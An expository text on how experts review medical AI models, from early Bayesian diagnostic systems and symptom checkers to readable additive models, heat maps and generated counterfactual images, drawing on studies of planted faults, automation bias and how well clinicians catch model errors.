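*Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) compared QMR, DXplain, Iliad and Meditel, diagnostic programs that doctors could buy by the early 1990s. Ten expert clinicians wrote up 105 difficult cases based on real patients, and the researchers entered each case into each program using that program's own vocabulary. The programs listed the correct diagnosis in 52% to 71% of cases, and none was best on every measure.

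On average, the programs suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses that the experts considered reasonable. Each program also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but agreed were relevant. Experts can therefore recognise good suggestions that they failed to make, which is a reason to have them review a system's answers as well as asking them what to put in it.

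A program's accuracy alone does not show how much it helps a doctor. In *Enhancement of Clinicians' Diagnostic Reasoning by Computer-Based Consultation* (1999), Friedman, Elstein and colleagues had 216 people, a third of them senior medical students and the rest doctors, work through nine cases each, first alone and then with Iliad or QMR. Their lists of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 39.5% of cases before they used the program and 45.4% afterwards. Some of that gain may have come from thinking about the case a second time.

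The best evidence that a Bayesian network can improve care comes from a trial of TREAT, a system that recommends antibiotics for hospital patients before laboratory tests identify the bacteria. TREAT combines the probable source of the infection, the likely bacteria and local resistance to each drug, then weighs the expected benefit of treatment against its costs and side effects. In 2006 Mical Paul and colleagues reported the trial, which randomly assigned hospital wards in Israel, Germany and Italy to use TREAT or not. Among patients whose bacteria were later identified, 73% on the wards with TREAT had received a suitable antibiotic from the start, compared with 64% on the other wards.

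TREAT had some advantages over a general diagnostic program. It dealt with one urgent decision, and laboratory results soon showed whether a drug had been suitable. Its builders could also adjust it to each hospital's bacteria, which reduces the kind of problem HEPAR II had when it moved from Warsaw to Rotterdam. But the trial measured the effect of using the whole system, not whether experts had found the network's errors beforehand or whether doctors noticed when its advice was wrong.

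Massachusetts General Hospital developed DXplain in the 1980s, and it is still in use. In a 2025 paper in *JAMA Network Open*, Feldman and colleagues compared it with two language models, Gemini 1.5 and ChatGPT running GPT-4, on 36 unpublished cases.

| Information given | DXplain | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without laboratory results | 56% | 42% | 39% |
| With laboratory results | 72% | 64% | 58% |

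Each figure is the share of cases in which the system's list included the correct diagnosis. DXplain, whose content doctors had maintained by hand for about 40 years, was competitive with two general-purpose language models. The differences between DXplain and the language models were not statistically significant, and much stronger language models have appeared since. DXplain and the language models also missed different diagnoses, so a doctor who consulted both would have seen more of the correct ones. But DXplain uses scores, so this result is weak evidence about Bayesian networks in particular.

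### Symptom checkers for the public

A symptom checker asks members of the public about their symptoms and suggests possible causes or where to seek care. It has to work without a doctor there to notice an odd question or reject an implausible answer.

*A System for Automated General Medical Diagnosis using Bayesian Networks* (Zagorecki, Orzechowski and Hołownia, 2013) describes an early version of a diagnostic system from the Polish company Infermedica. Doctors chose which symptoms to connect to each disease and supplied the probabilities, and the company asked them to rely more on published research than on their own experience. The network had over 150 diseases and 600 symptoms. It treated diseases as independent of one another, an assumption the paper calls "obviously incorrect".

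Infermedica's complete network was too slow to choose the next question within a second, so a program split it into smaller networks. The program kept diseases with similar symptoms together where it could, but the split still removed some connections between them. In the small fever network, putting flu and pneumonia in separate networks would mean that a diagnosis of flu no longer made pneumonia less likely. Doctors could have approved every probability in the original network without checking how the split affected the diagnoses. They would have to test the version patients use to catch such a problem.

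People used the system more than 97,000 times in about its first two months. In response to early feedback, the builders limited the number of questions, because long sessions seldom ended in a confident diagnosis. They had no way to follow up with users and find out what was wrong with them, and some users were just trying the system out with invented symptoms. The builders could therefore learn very little from these sessions about how often the system was right.

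Infermedica has since carried out review on a much larger scale. *The multi-step clinical validation process at Infermedica* describes a team of over twenty doctors who add to the content every day and test each new medical concept, including how well it fits with existing ones. Infermedica's *Building a quality digital medical knowledge base* credits this process, which includes peer review, with preventing mistakes. That is plausible, but it is the company's own account, and showing how well the process works would require a record of the errors found before and after release.

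The British company Babylon offered a better-known symptom checker. Its researchers described the diagnostic part as a Bayesian network of diseases, symptoms and risk factors. The rates of diseases and risk factors came from health statistics, and several doctors independently estimated other probabilities, such as how often a disease causes a symptom. The network was therefore largely expert-built. Other parts of the product interpreted what users typed and decided how urgently they needed care.

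In a 2020 study of 30 written cases, Babylon reported that its system ranked the correct disease first in 70% of cases, compared with 75.3% for doctors, and in the top three in 96.7%, compared with 90.3% for doctors. *A Novel Bayesian General Medical Diagnostic Assistant Achieves Superior Accuracy With Sparse History* (Jones and Jones, 2022) cites these results.

Meanwhile David Watkins, a British cancer specialist, had been entering cases into the public version and posting the results online. In one widely reported example, the symptom checker suggested a panic attack or depression for a woman of about 60 who smoked and had sudden chest pain, but suggested a possible heart problem for a man with the same symptoms. In February 2020, Babylon said that Watkins had run about 2,400 tests and that its own clinicians had found genuine errors in 20 of them, according to TechCrunch.

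Twenty errors in 2,400 tests is under 1%, but Watkins was looking for failures, so that figure does not measure how often real patients got bad advice. Comparing a pair of cases was useful here because changing only the patient's sex made the problem obvious to anyone who knows that women have heart attacks too. Like the swine fever comparisons, this required no access to the network itself.

It is not clear whether the network was at fault. Heart attacks are less common in women of that age than in men, so correct probabilities might still rank panic first. The mistake could have been failing to warn about a less likely but far more dangerous cause. Heckerman and Nathwani's test of Pathfinder took the harm from such mistakes into account. A cardiologist who reviewed only Babylon's probability tables could have approved them all and still missed such a mistake.

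Jones and Jones also point out that many diagnostic networks count some evidence twice. For example, a network may count both an X-ray and an ultrasound scan that show an enlarged left upper chamber of the heart, although the second test adds little to the first.

Jones and Jones built a rival system to address such weaknesses, and it ranked the correct disease first in 93% of 30 public cases. They ran the comparison themselves, so an independent test on new cases would be more convincing.

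### Why few Bayesian networks reached routine care

Researchers have published many medical Bayesian networks with reasonable accuracy. Polotskaya, Muñoz-Valencia and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Networks for the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Diseases*, reviewed 60 papers and reported an average score above 0.75 for separating patients with and without a condition, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. That may be good enough for some decisions but not others, and it does not show whether a doctor would have time to use the network or who would keep it up to date.

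Entering a patient's findings took long enough to be a serious obstacle for the early systems. According to Miller, a full INTERNIST-1 consultation took a doctor 60 to 90 minutes, including translating the case into the system's vocabulary. QMR was much quicker, but doctors still had to learn it. When the team gave away early copies at a medical conference, they found that an hour's lecture was not enough and doctors needed to practise with an experienced user beside them. Miller suspects that sales later faltered because buyers did not get this training. Reviewing the disease profiles more carefully would not have solved either problem.

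Slow calculation was once an obstacle too. QMR-DT took an average of 94 minutes per case on a 1990 personal computer, compared with 5 to 20 seconds for QMR. Faster machines and better methods have since made this much less of a problem, although Infermedica was still splitting its network to save time in 2013.

Maintaining these systems still takes a lot of work. Miller estimates that building and maintaining the INTERNIST-1 and QMR content took about 50 person-years. When Pople designed a successor that could represent timing, severity and anatomy, Myers calculated that filling it in would take a "person-century" and gave up on it. The simpler profiles stayed in use partly because doctors could manage to maintain them, even though their omissions were well known.

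Miller also says that research funders stop paying once a system needs continuing development more than new ideas. The system then needs support from a hospital, a community of users or a company. QMR went to a company and is no longer on sale, while Babylon collapsed in 2023 after running out of money. A network can therefore disappear even if its medical content is sound, so the number of networks still in use is a poor measure of how well experts reviewed them.

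## Readable models learned from patient data

A program can learn a model from hospital records within days, whereas QMR's content took years of work, but it also learns any habits and recording mistakes in those records. Some learned models are simple enough that doctors can read them and correct what looks wrong. A pneumonia project in the 1990s is the standard example of why this matters.

### The asthma rule

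The project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of patients, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each of the patient's findings. AUC measures how well a model separates patients who died from those who survived, and guessing scores 0.5. On a second set, the neural network's lead was only about 0.02.

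Another program in the project learned if-then rules. It was less accurate, but people could read its rules, and one of them was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, remarks that nobody needs a medical background to question this. The project's doctors said the pattern in the data was probably real. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so they had probably admitted these patients at once, some directly to intensive care. People with asthma probably also notice breathing trouble and seek help sooner. Prompt, aggressive treatment would then have cut their death rate below that of other patients.

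The 2015 paper states this explanation as fact, while Caruana's later account presents it as the doctors' judgement. Neither mentions anyone checking how quickly the asthmatics received treatment.

The team was sure that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could have checked by entering the same patient with and without asthma, and they knew several ways to remove the pattern, such as retraining without asthmatics. They worried instead about what else the network might have learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially aggressive treatment, for example, the network might rate them as low-risk, and nobody would know to check for it. They therefore chose logistic regression over the neural network. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the negative weight on asthma and change it to zero or a positive number.

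The model's builders, not the doctors, first noticed this odd rule. The doctors then worked out why the data supported it.

### A model made of separate curves

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second set of pneumonia patients with an additive model. Besides a curve for each input, it has terms for some pairs of inputs:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the probability of death and β₀ is a constant. Each fᵢ is a curve for one input, such as age. Each fᵢⱼ is a grid of values for a pair of inputs, which the builder can display as a coloured map. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

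A program builds the curves from many small decision trees. It fits each input separately first, then looks for pairs of inputs that explain some of the remaining error. Repeating the training on 100 resampled sets of patients shows how much each curve depends on chance.

A doctor can work out a prediction by hand by adding up the scores. A patient with average values scores about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. Being 86 adds about 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. An 86-year-old with that fever and otherwise average findings scores about −0.85, a risk of about 30%.

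The pairs let one input change the effect of another. Among patients without cancer, the risk rises with age, but among those with cancer it is highest in the youngest. The first version of the small neural network for pneumonia can also be read as a model of this kind. Fever adds 5.20, and the pair of fever and flu subtracts 2.70, which represents explaining away.

The pneumonia model has 46 single curves and 10 pairs, which the program chose from 1,035 possible pairs. On 4,352 patients held out for testing, its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which combines too many decision trees for anyone to read as a whole. The neural network's AUC of 0.86 was measured on the other set of patients, so it is not comparable with these figures. But Caruana says the additive model is as accurate as the best neural networks from the original project.

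When Caruana and colleagues read the curves, they found the asthma pattern again. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death, and Caruana's later account adds heart disease. They suspect the same cause as for asthma, since these patients are already under medical care and probably get help quickly. Nobody had questioned these patterns in the 1990s because the rule-learning program had not produced rules about these conditions.

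This is good evidence that reading a model can reveal unexpected patterns, though the researchers only suspected that these were errors and called for further investigation. The original team had chosen logistic regression because they could read it. If their model included chest pain and lung disease, it had a visible weight for each, and either those weights did not show the pattern or the team missed it. Caruana and colleagues do not report the weights.

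Some of the curves reflected how staff had recorded the data. The curve for heart rate was flat from 40 to 120 beats per minute because no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Staff had apparently entered every normal heart rate as 0, the value recorded for 91% of the patients. Other features were harder to explain. The risk jumps slightly at age 67, perhaps because people in the 1990s retired at about 65 and their insurance changed. It jumps again at 86, perhaps because doctors treated very old patients differently. Caruana and colleagues say they cannot yet tell whether such details are real, the result of an unmeasured variable, or just noise.

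### Right for prediction, dangerous for treatment

Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not expose the asthma problem, because asthmatics there really do die of pneumonia less often than other patients. Suppose pneumonia kills 20% of asthmatics treated at home, 5% of those in intensive care and 11% of other patients. If 95% of asthmatics go to intensive care, 5.75% of all asthmatics die (0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 20%), about half the rate for other patients.

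An insurer forecasting deaths should use the 5.75% figure, and Caruana gives insurance as a case where the asthma pattern improves predictions. A hospital that used the same figure to decide whom to treat at home would choose the asthmatics, whose risk at home is 20%.

This is partly an error of grounding. The builders call the output "risk of death", but it is the risk of death given the care these patients received. It is also a structural error, because a model used to decide admission needs a variable for treatment, and this one has none. A Bayesian network with probabilities from the same records could contain the same error, even if experts had drawn its arrows. A network with probabilities from the project's doctors probably would not, because the doctors already believed that asthma was dangerous.

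### What editing a curve changes

An expert who objects to a curve can delete or redraw it. Caruana and colleagues shift every curve to average zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not raise or lower the predictions overall.

Deciding what should replace the asthma curve is harder. Deleting it treats asthma as making no difference, which the doctors did not believe. The records are little help in choosing a positive value, because few asthmatics went without prompt treatment. An expert would have to estimate the value, and such estimates can differ widely, as they did among the swine fever vets.

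Deleting one curve also leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so part of an error can remain when inputs are correlated. Suppose prompt treatment lowers an asthmatic's total by 0.6, and most asthmatics wheeze. The program may split the effect, giving −0.4 to asthma and −0.2 to wheezing. If a doctor then deletes the asthma curve, everyone who wheezes still scores 0.2 too low, whether or not they have asthma. If the builder instead removes asthma from the data and retrains, the program may move most of the −0.6 to wheezing, where a reader is less likely to recognise it. Caruana therefore recommends keeping such variables in the data and editing the model after training.

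Additive models are appealing because people can read them one curve at a time, but Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, found an intensive care model in which a doctor could not judge some curves separately. The model had one curve for a patient's total score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, and others for the separate scores that make up the total.

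### Reading a formula and using it

The pricing formula in the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one. The researchers noticed this weakness by reading the formula, and used the weakness to choose apartments that it would price badly. They say this would have been harder with a black box.

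The participants were using the formula, not looking for its faults. The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups, one of which had no model. For the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the $350,000 figure stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not (p = 0.003). Both did worse than the group without a model. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the formula did not significantly change how far people departed from its price.

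A second experiment, with prices typical of the whole United States, gave similar results. In the third, people first priced the apartments themselves, and the harm disappeared. It returned in the fourth, except among people who saw a warning note.

One possible reason is that people in the first two experiments had to guess what price the formula would predict before giving their own estimate. Those who could see the formula guessed a high price and may have kept their own estimate close to it. Those who could not see it guessed lower, apparently because they assumed it would allow for the odd layout. But the harm remained when the researchers left out this step in the fourth experiment, so information overload may also have contributed.

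Seeing the formula did not make people better at correcting its mistakes in any of the four experiments. This is compatible with the pneumonia case, where people searched the model for faults before anyone used it. But the experiments suggest that hospitals should not rely on doctors to notice such faults while treating patients, even if every weight is on the screen.

### How many planted faults data scientists found

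Researchers can measure how many errors reviewers miss only if they know how many there are. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) ran a study with a known number of errors, using 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Each received a model that predicted from 1994 census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six had an additive model with its curves, and the other five had a model that people cannot read directly, with SHAP charts to explain it.

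The researchers planted four faults in the data and added two questions about the model's limits.

| Problem | How it appeared in the test | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values filled in badly | The researchers changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| One category under several names | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were separate kinds of work | 1 of 11 |
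| The same information included twice | Education appeared both as a category and as a number | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary bands | Weekly working hours were in bands of 30 | 3 of 11 |
| Old data | A question asked whether the model would work well today | 10 of 11 |
| Too little evidence | A question asked how to improve the model after seeing 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |

The data scientists noticed the four planted faults in only 11 of 44 opportunities (25%), even though a question directed them to each affected input and the scoring gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. They did much better on the last two problems, but those questions nearly gave away the answer.

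The fault in the age data produced a spike at 38 in the model's predictions. One participant with an additive model remarked on the spike, could not explain it, and decided it made sense because the chart showed it so clearly. On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the input names so that the least important input appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but rated it about as ready for use as the others did. Across both groups, about two-thirds rated its readiness above neutral. People with more experience of machine learning gave lower ratings.

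People read the additive model's charts more accurately and with less effort than SHAP explanations, and were more sceptical of the model when the names were wrong. Even so, most could not explain what the scores in the charts meant.

A doctor reviewing a medical model would know more about the subject than these people knew about incomes in 1994. But it takes no special knowledge to doubt that people's chances of a high income jump at 38 and then fall. Kruschel and colleagues' study of bicycle rentals also suggests that clear curves are not enough.

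### Doctors reading curves

Hegselmann and colleagues asked 12 doctors at University Hospital Münster in Germany to review part of an additive model that uses data from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care to predict whether the patient will die in hospital. After a ten-minute video, each doctor read eight charts, four for single inputs and four for pairs of inputs. The researchers had chosen four charts that agreed with medical knowledge and four that did not.

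The doctors understood the charts fairly well. They correctly judged 83% of statements about them, such as "a breathing rate of 35 carries a lower risk than a rate of 30". Guessing would give 50%. Specialists scored 89% and trainees 78%. On average, the doctors felt certain that they had understood.

The doctors then had to decide whether to keep each chart in the model, and they hardly agreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was 0.01. Hegselmann and colleagues think the doctors applied different standards. Some kept most charts and planned to treat the predictions with caution, while others kept only the charts that matched their medical knowledge.

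The study does not report how many of the four faulty charts the doctors rejected, but the alpha indicates that, as a group, they barely separated the charts that the researchers considered faulty from the others. If each doctor had rejected three-quarters of the faulty charts and one-quarter of the sound ones, alpha would have been about 0.25, which is above the 95% confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.10. The researchers' classification may be partly to blame, since they had found it difficult to decide which charts went against medical knowledge.

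A later review at the same hospital covered a whole model, which predicted whether patients would have to return to intensive care within three days of leaving it. Two senior physicians and the model's developer spent four hours together reviewing 80 curves and five pairs, or about three minutes on each. They saw problems with 33 and removed 18.

The clearest errors were in five curves for a blood-clotting test. The charts also showed how many patients had each value, which led the team to recognise that the hospital had changed how it measured clotting in 2019, so the curves no longer applied. Nobody had raised this before the review. The team removed six curves at least partly because they contradicted medical knowledge. The most common reason for removal was that nobody could say what a curve meant, which applied to ten curves, including all five pairs. The model predicted no worse without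 the 18 removed curves.

The physicians also said that they tended to make up explanations for curves without clear evidence, and that they were more inclined to trust the program when a curve was hard to understand. This is a reason to be cautious about the explanations of the asthma and chest-pain patterns too, even though they are plausible. The physicians also found it unnatural to judge one measurement at a time, because on the ward they consider many together.

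Reading every term carefully is practical only for a small model. Caruana and colleagues also built a model with 4,456 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Reviewing them at three minutes each would take more than 220 hours, about as long as checking every number in Pathfinder. Caruana and colleagues examined only the six terms that added most to the risk for each of three patients.

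Making a model small enough to read can also reduce its accuracy. When Hegselmann and colleagues cut the number of inputs from 714 to 34, the AUC fell from 0.872 to 0.850.

### Asking doctors for their own ranking

Another way to find errors is to have doctors rank groups of patients by risk and compare their ranking with the data. *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* did this with rules that a program had learned from intensive-care records. Each rule picks out a group of patients. The researchers ranked the groups by how many patients had died, clinicians ranked them from medical knowledge and experience, and the researchers subtracted one rank from the other:

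difference = rank in the records − clinicians' rank

A large difference between the clinicians' ranking of risk and the ranking from patient records means either that the clinicians misjudged the risk or that something hidden in the data affects it. The asthma rule would have stood out, because doctors would have ranked asthmatics with pneumonia high for risk of death, but they ranked low in the records.

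*Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019) reports examples of both kinds. Clinicians appeared to overestimate how much old age increases the risk of death. Other disagreements led the researchers to a hidden factor (whether a patient had a breathing tube) and to a problem with the blood oxygen data.

This approach has a practical advantage over reading curves because doctors who have already ranked the patients can less easily explain the difference away. A doctor who sees a strange curve can think of a reason for it, as the Münster physicians did. Having people price an apartment before they see the model is similar. The method will still miss any error that the clinicians share with the data, and it can compare only the groups that the program's rules define.

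Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025) have since applied the method to deciding when a child in intensive care can breathe without a tube, in *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness in the pediatric intensive care unit*. They trained the model on records from one unit and also tested it on patients from another, which can reveal patterns that come from one unit's practices.

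Researchers in Leiden have built a readable model that uses rules to group intensive care patients by their risk of having to return after discharge. They hope that doctors who can see why a patient's risk is high will order more tests or delay the discharge. Hospitals are not yet using the model to treat patients, according to ICT&health's *Explainable AI helps doctors assess safe ICU discharge*.

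### Estimating how many errors remain

The pneumonia researchers and the team that reviewed the whole Münster model could not say how many faults they had missed, because nobody knew how many there were. If researchers planted faults, as Kaur and colleagues did, they could measure what share of them doctors find. That share would be only a guide to how well doctors find real faults, which may be easier or harder to spot.

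Two separate reviews of the same model would give a rough estimate of the number of faults without planting any. Suppose one doctor finds 12 faulty curves and another finds 10, and six of these are the same. The second doctor found half of the first doctor's 12, which suggests that the 10 are about half of all the faults, or about 20 in total. Together the doctors found 16, so about four remain undetected. The estimate will be too low if some faults are hard for any doctor to see, as mistakes from shared training probably are. The doctors would also need to agree on what counts as a fault, which the 12 doctors in Münster did not.

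## How experts review neural networks and language models

The doctors in Münster could read their model one curve at a time. A neural network that classifies photographs has millions of weights and a large language model has billions, so experts have to review them indirectly. For an image classifier, they usually look at a heat map or a set of altered images. For a language model, they can look at the answer, the reasoning written with it, or a diagram of what happens inside the model.

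### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's answer. In the simplest method, a program calculates, for each pixel, how much the answer would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. SmoothGrad refines this method by averaging the results over many noisy copies of the image.

Researchers have often used such methods to look for shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the right answer in the training data but have no real connection with it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a well-known demonstration that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them, and a network that relied on the type of scanner to detect hip fractures. Like the asthma rule for pneumonia, a shortcut can work well until another hospital uses the model.

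A heat map shows which pixels are important, but not what matters about them. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues point out that dermatologists describe a mole by features that overlap in the image, such as its number of colours and its pattern of pigment. If the heat map highlights the whole mole, the classifier could be using any of these features.

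The calculation can also mislead, for example in the small neural network for pneumonia when a patient has fever and flu. In the original version, the score changes at a rate of −2.70 as the flu input rises slightly, so flu would appear to be evidence against pneumonia. In the altered version, which gives every patient the same output as the original, the rate is +2.49, so flu would appear to be evidence for pneumonia. The calculation measures the effect of a tiny change in the input, while a doctor wants to know what the network's output would be if the patient did not have flu.

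### Shortcuts that the reviewer does not suspect

Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray. To test whether explanations would reveal such a shortcut, they trained networks on images containing a planted one: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. The networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. They called a network faulty if adding the shortcut to other images made it switch to the associated answer more than 85% of the time.

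They then compared each heat map with an ideal one that marked only the shortcut, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. When the hand X-rays contained the tag, maps from the faulty network scored between 0.65 and 0.81. Maps from a sound network, which did not use the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.61. For dog breeds, the score ranges of the faulty and sound networks overlapped. A tag that appears bright in a heat map is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it. None of the heat-map methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

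A reviewer who does not suspect the tag may look only at images without it. On hand X-rays without the tag, three of the four heat-map methods gave fairly different maps for the faulty and sound networks. But a hospital that has bought one network has no sound copy to compare it with, and the differences do not reveal the tag, which is absent from these images.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some saw heat maps, others saw the training images that had most influenced an answer, and others saw scores for how strongly named concepts, such as stripes, affected the answer. The researchers warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median rating, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

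| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Heat maps and concept scores made people somewhat more doubtful about the faulty model, but they rejected it only if they had received a warning and could see a score for the right concept. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works when the user does not already know about the shortcut.

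*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes this. It proposes a common measure of how well different kinds of explanation reveal unknown shortcuts, and finds that some kinds may reveal them. Even when an explanation reveals a shortcut, someone still has to notice it and recognise it as a fault.

Medical specialists might do better than these participants because they can guess which shortcuts a model is likely to use. A radiologist may know, for example, that one hospital tags its X-rays and also treats the sickest patients. The result for concept scores suggests asking specialists for such guesses before showing anyone an explanation.

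### Clinicians who follow a biased model

In the engineer's case, the explanation might not reveal the fault. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) report a randomised trial that tested what happens when it does. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants used written histories, test results and chest X-rays to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

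Each clinician diagnosed two patients alone, then six with a model's predictions. For three of the six, the researchers used a deliberately biased model. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations based on the X-ray image. The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without a model, and it changed as follows when they saw a model's predictions.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions with explanations |
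|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, explanations improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), which would leave about four-fifths of the harm. Given the width of that interval, explanations may have had no benefit or may have prevented more than half of the harm.

The explanations did show signs of the bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80. To use that clue, a clinician had to notice that the coloured area covered bone, realise that bone is irrelevant to pneumonia, and distrust the prediction. An engineer looking for faults would have had more time and could have compared many patients.

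Automation bias can sharply reduce radiologists' accuracy, as shown in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that the review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

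Other studies report much less harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, then saw a model's advice. They abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%). *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that adopting a wrong AI diagnosis made pathologists less accurate in 12 observations (0.2%).

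These low figures are not directly comparable with the mammogram results, because they count all assessments, including those where the advice was right. If a model is wrong for one patient in 50 and doctors accept half of its mistakes, they accept wrong advice in only 1% of assessments, even though they miss half of the errors they could have caught. The specialists in *Stuck on Suggestions* also made their own estimates before seeing the advice, a step that helped people in the apartment study correct the faulty prices.

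Newer explanations have modestly improved accuracy with ordinary models. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a model's predictions raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy in reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding SmoothGrad heat maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant gain. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists were 2.8 percentage points more accurate with explanations in dermatological terms than with a standard AI system. This improvement does not show how many of the system's mistakes the dermatologists caught.

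### Altered images and two dermatologists

A counterfactual image is a photograph altered just enough to change the classifier's answer. DeGrave and colleagues made these images by training a second neural network, called a generator, to produce two versions of each photograph, one that the classifier rates as benign and one that it rates as malignant. Both versions had to look realistic and stay close to the original. The researchers also modified an earlier method so that the generator would change only features that affect the classifier's answer.

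In one pair of images, the benign version has lighter, more even pigment and fewer brown spots on the surrounding skin. This suggests that the classifier uses both the pigment and the spots. A heat map could have marked the same areas, but it would not have shown which changes to them would affect the classifier's output.

The researchers used this method to examine five classifiers, including two smartphone apps, on images of melanoma and harmless skin growths that resemble it. Two dermatologists independently reviewed thousands of altered images in pairs, without knowing which version had been classified as malignant. For each pair, they said which image looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words.

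Many of the differences made medical sense. All five classifiers relied heavily on how dark the growth was, and all but ModelDerm treated darker pigment as a sign of melanoma, as dermatologists do. ModelDerm, which was trained only on ordinary photographs, treated darker pigment as a sign of a benign growth in magnified images taken with a dermatoscope.

Other differences involved the skin around the growth, including its hair, texture and colour. DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier, seemed less likely to predict melanoma when the image was pinker, while Scanoma, one of the apps, seemed more likely to. The researchers checked this by shifting the colours of 20,260 images with a simple program and running the classifiers again. The predictions changed in the directions the dermatologists' descriptions had implied. Lighting or camera settings could therefore change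 a classifier's diagnosis.

The dermatologists also noted that the versions the classifiers rated malignant often had darker surrounding skin, especially for a classifier trained only on light skin. DeGrave and colleagues could not tell whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone or to lighting, because the generator may change both together. Either response would be worrying in a product for patients with different skin colours.

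This is one of the clearest successes of expert review of neural networks. The dermatologists could report differences nobody had told them to expect, which participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study had struggled to do. The method divided the work sensibly. The generator found changes that affected the classifier's output, the dermatologists described them, and the colour test checked one description by experiment.

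The audit's detection rate is unknown because nobody knows how many shortcuts the classifiers had. The dermatologists could describe only changes they could see and put into words, and a change too subtle for a person to notice might still affect the classifier strongly. The method also provides little information about features that rarely occur in the chosen images, such as adhesive patches.

Agreement with experts was not a reliable sign of a model's quality. Scanoma's choices of which altered image looked malignant matched the dermatologists' most often, but other classifiers were more accurate. Physicians also approved the brain metastasis network, although it predicted poorly.

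The audit appeared in a journal as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), and other groups have developed the idea. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) describes a framework from Google in which specialists from several disciplines interpret the generated images. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* uses diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator, to add or remove signs of eye disease without changing the patient's blood vessels or optic disc. Experts in that study judged whether the images looked realistic. This kind of review needs that check, but the check does not measure how many faults the review would find.

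### Planted errors in language models' answers

Doctors can read a language model's answer without special tools. Researchers measure how many mistakes doctors catch by giving them answers that contain known errors.

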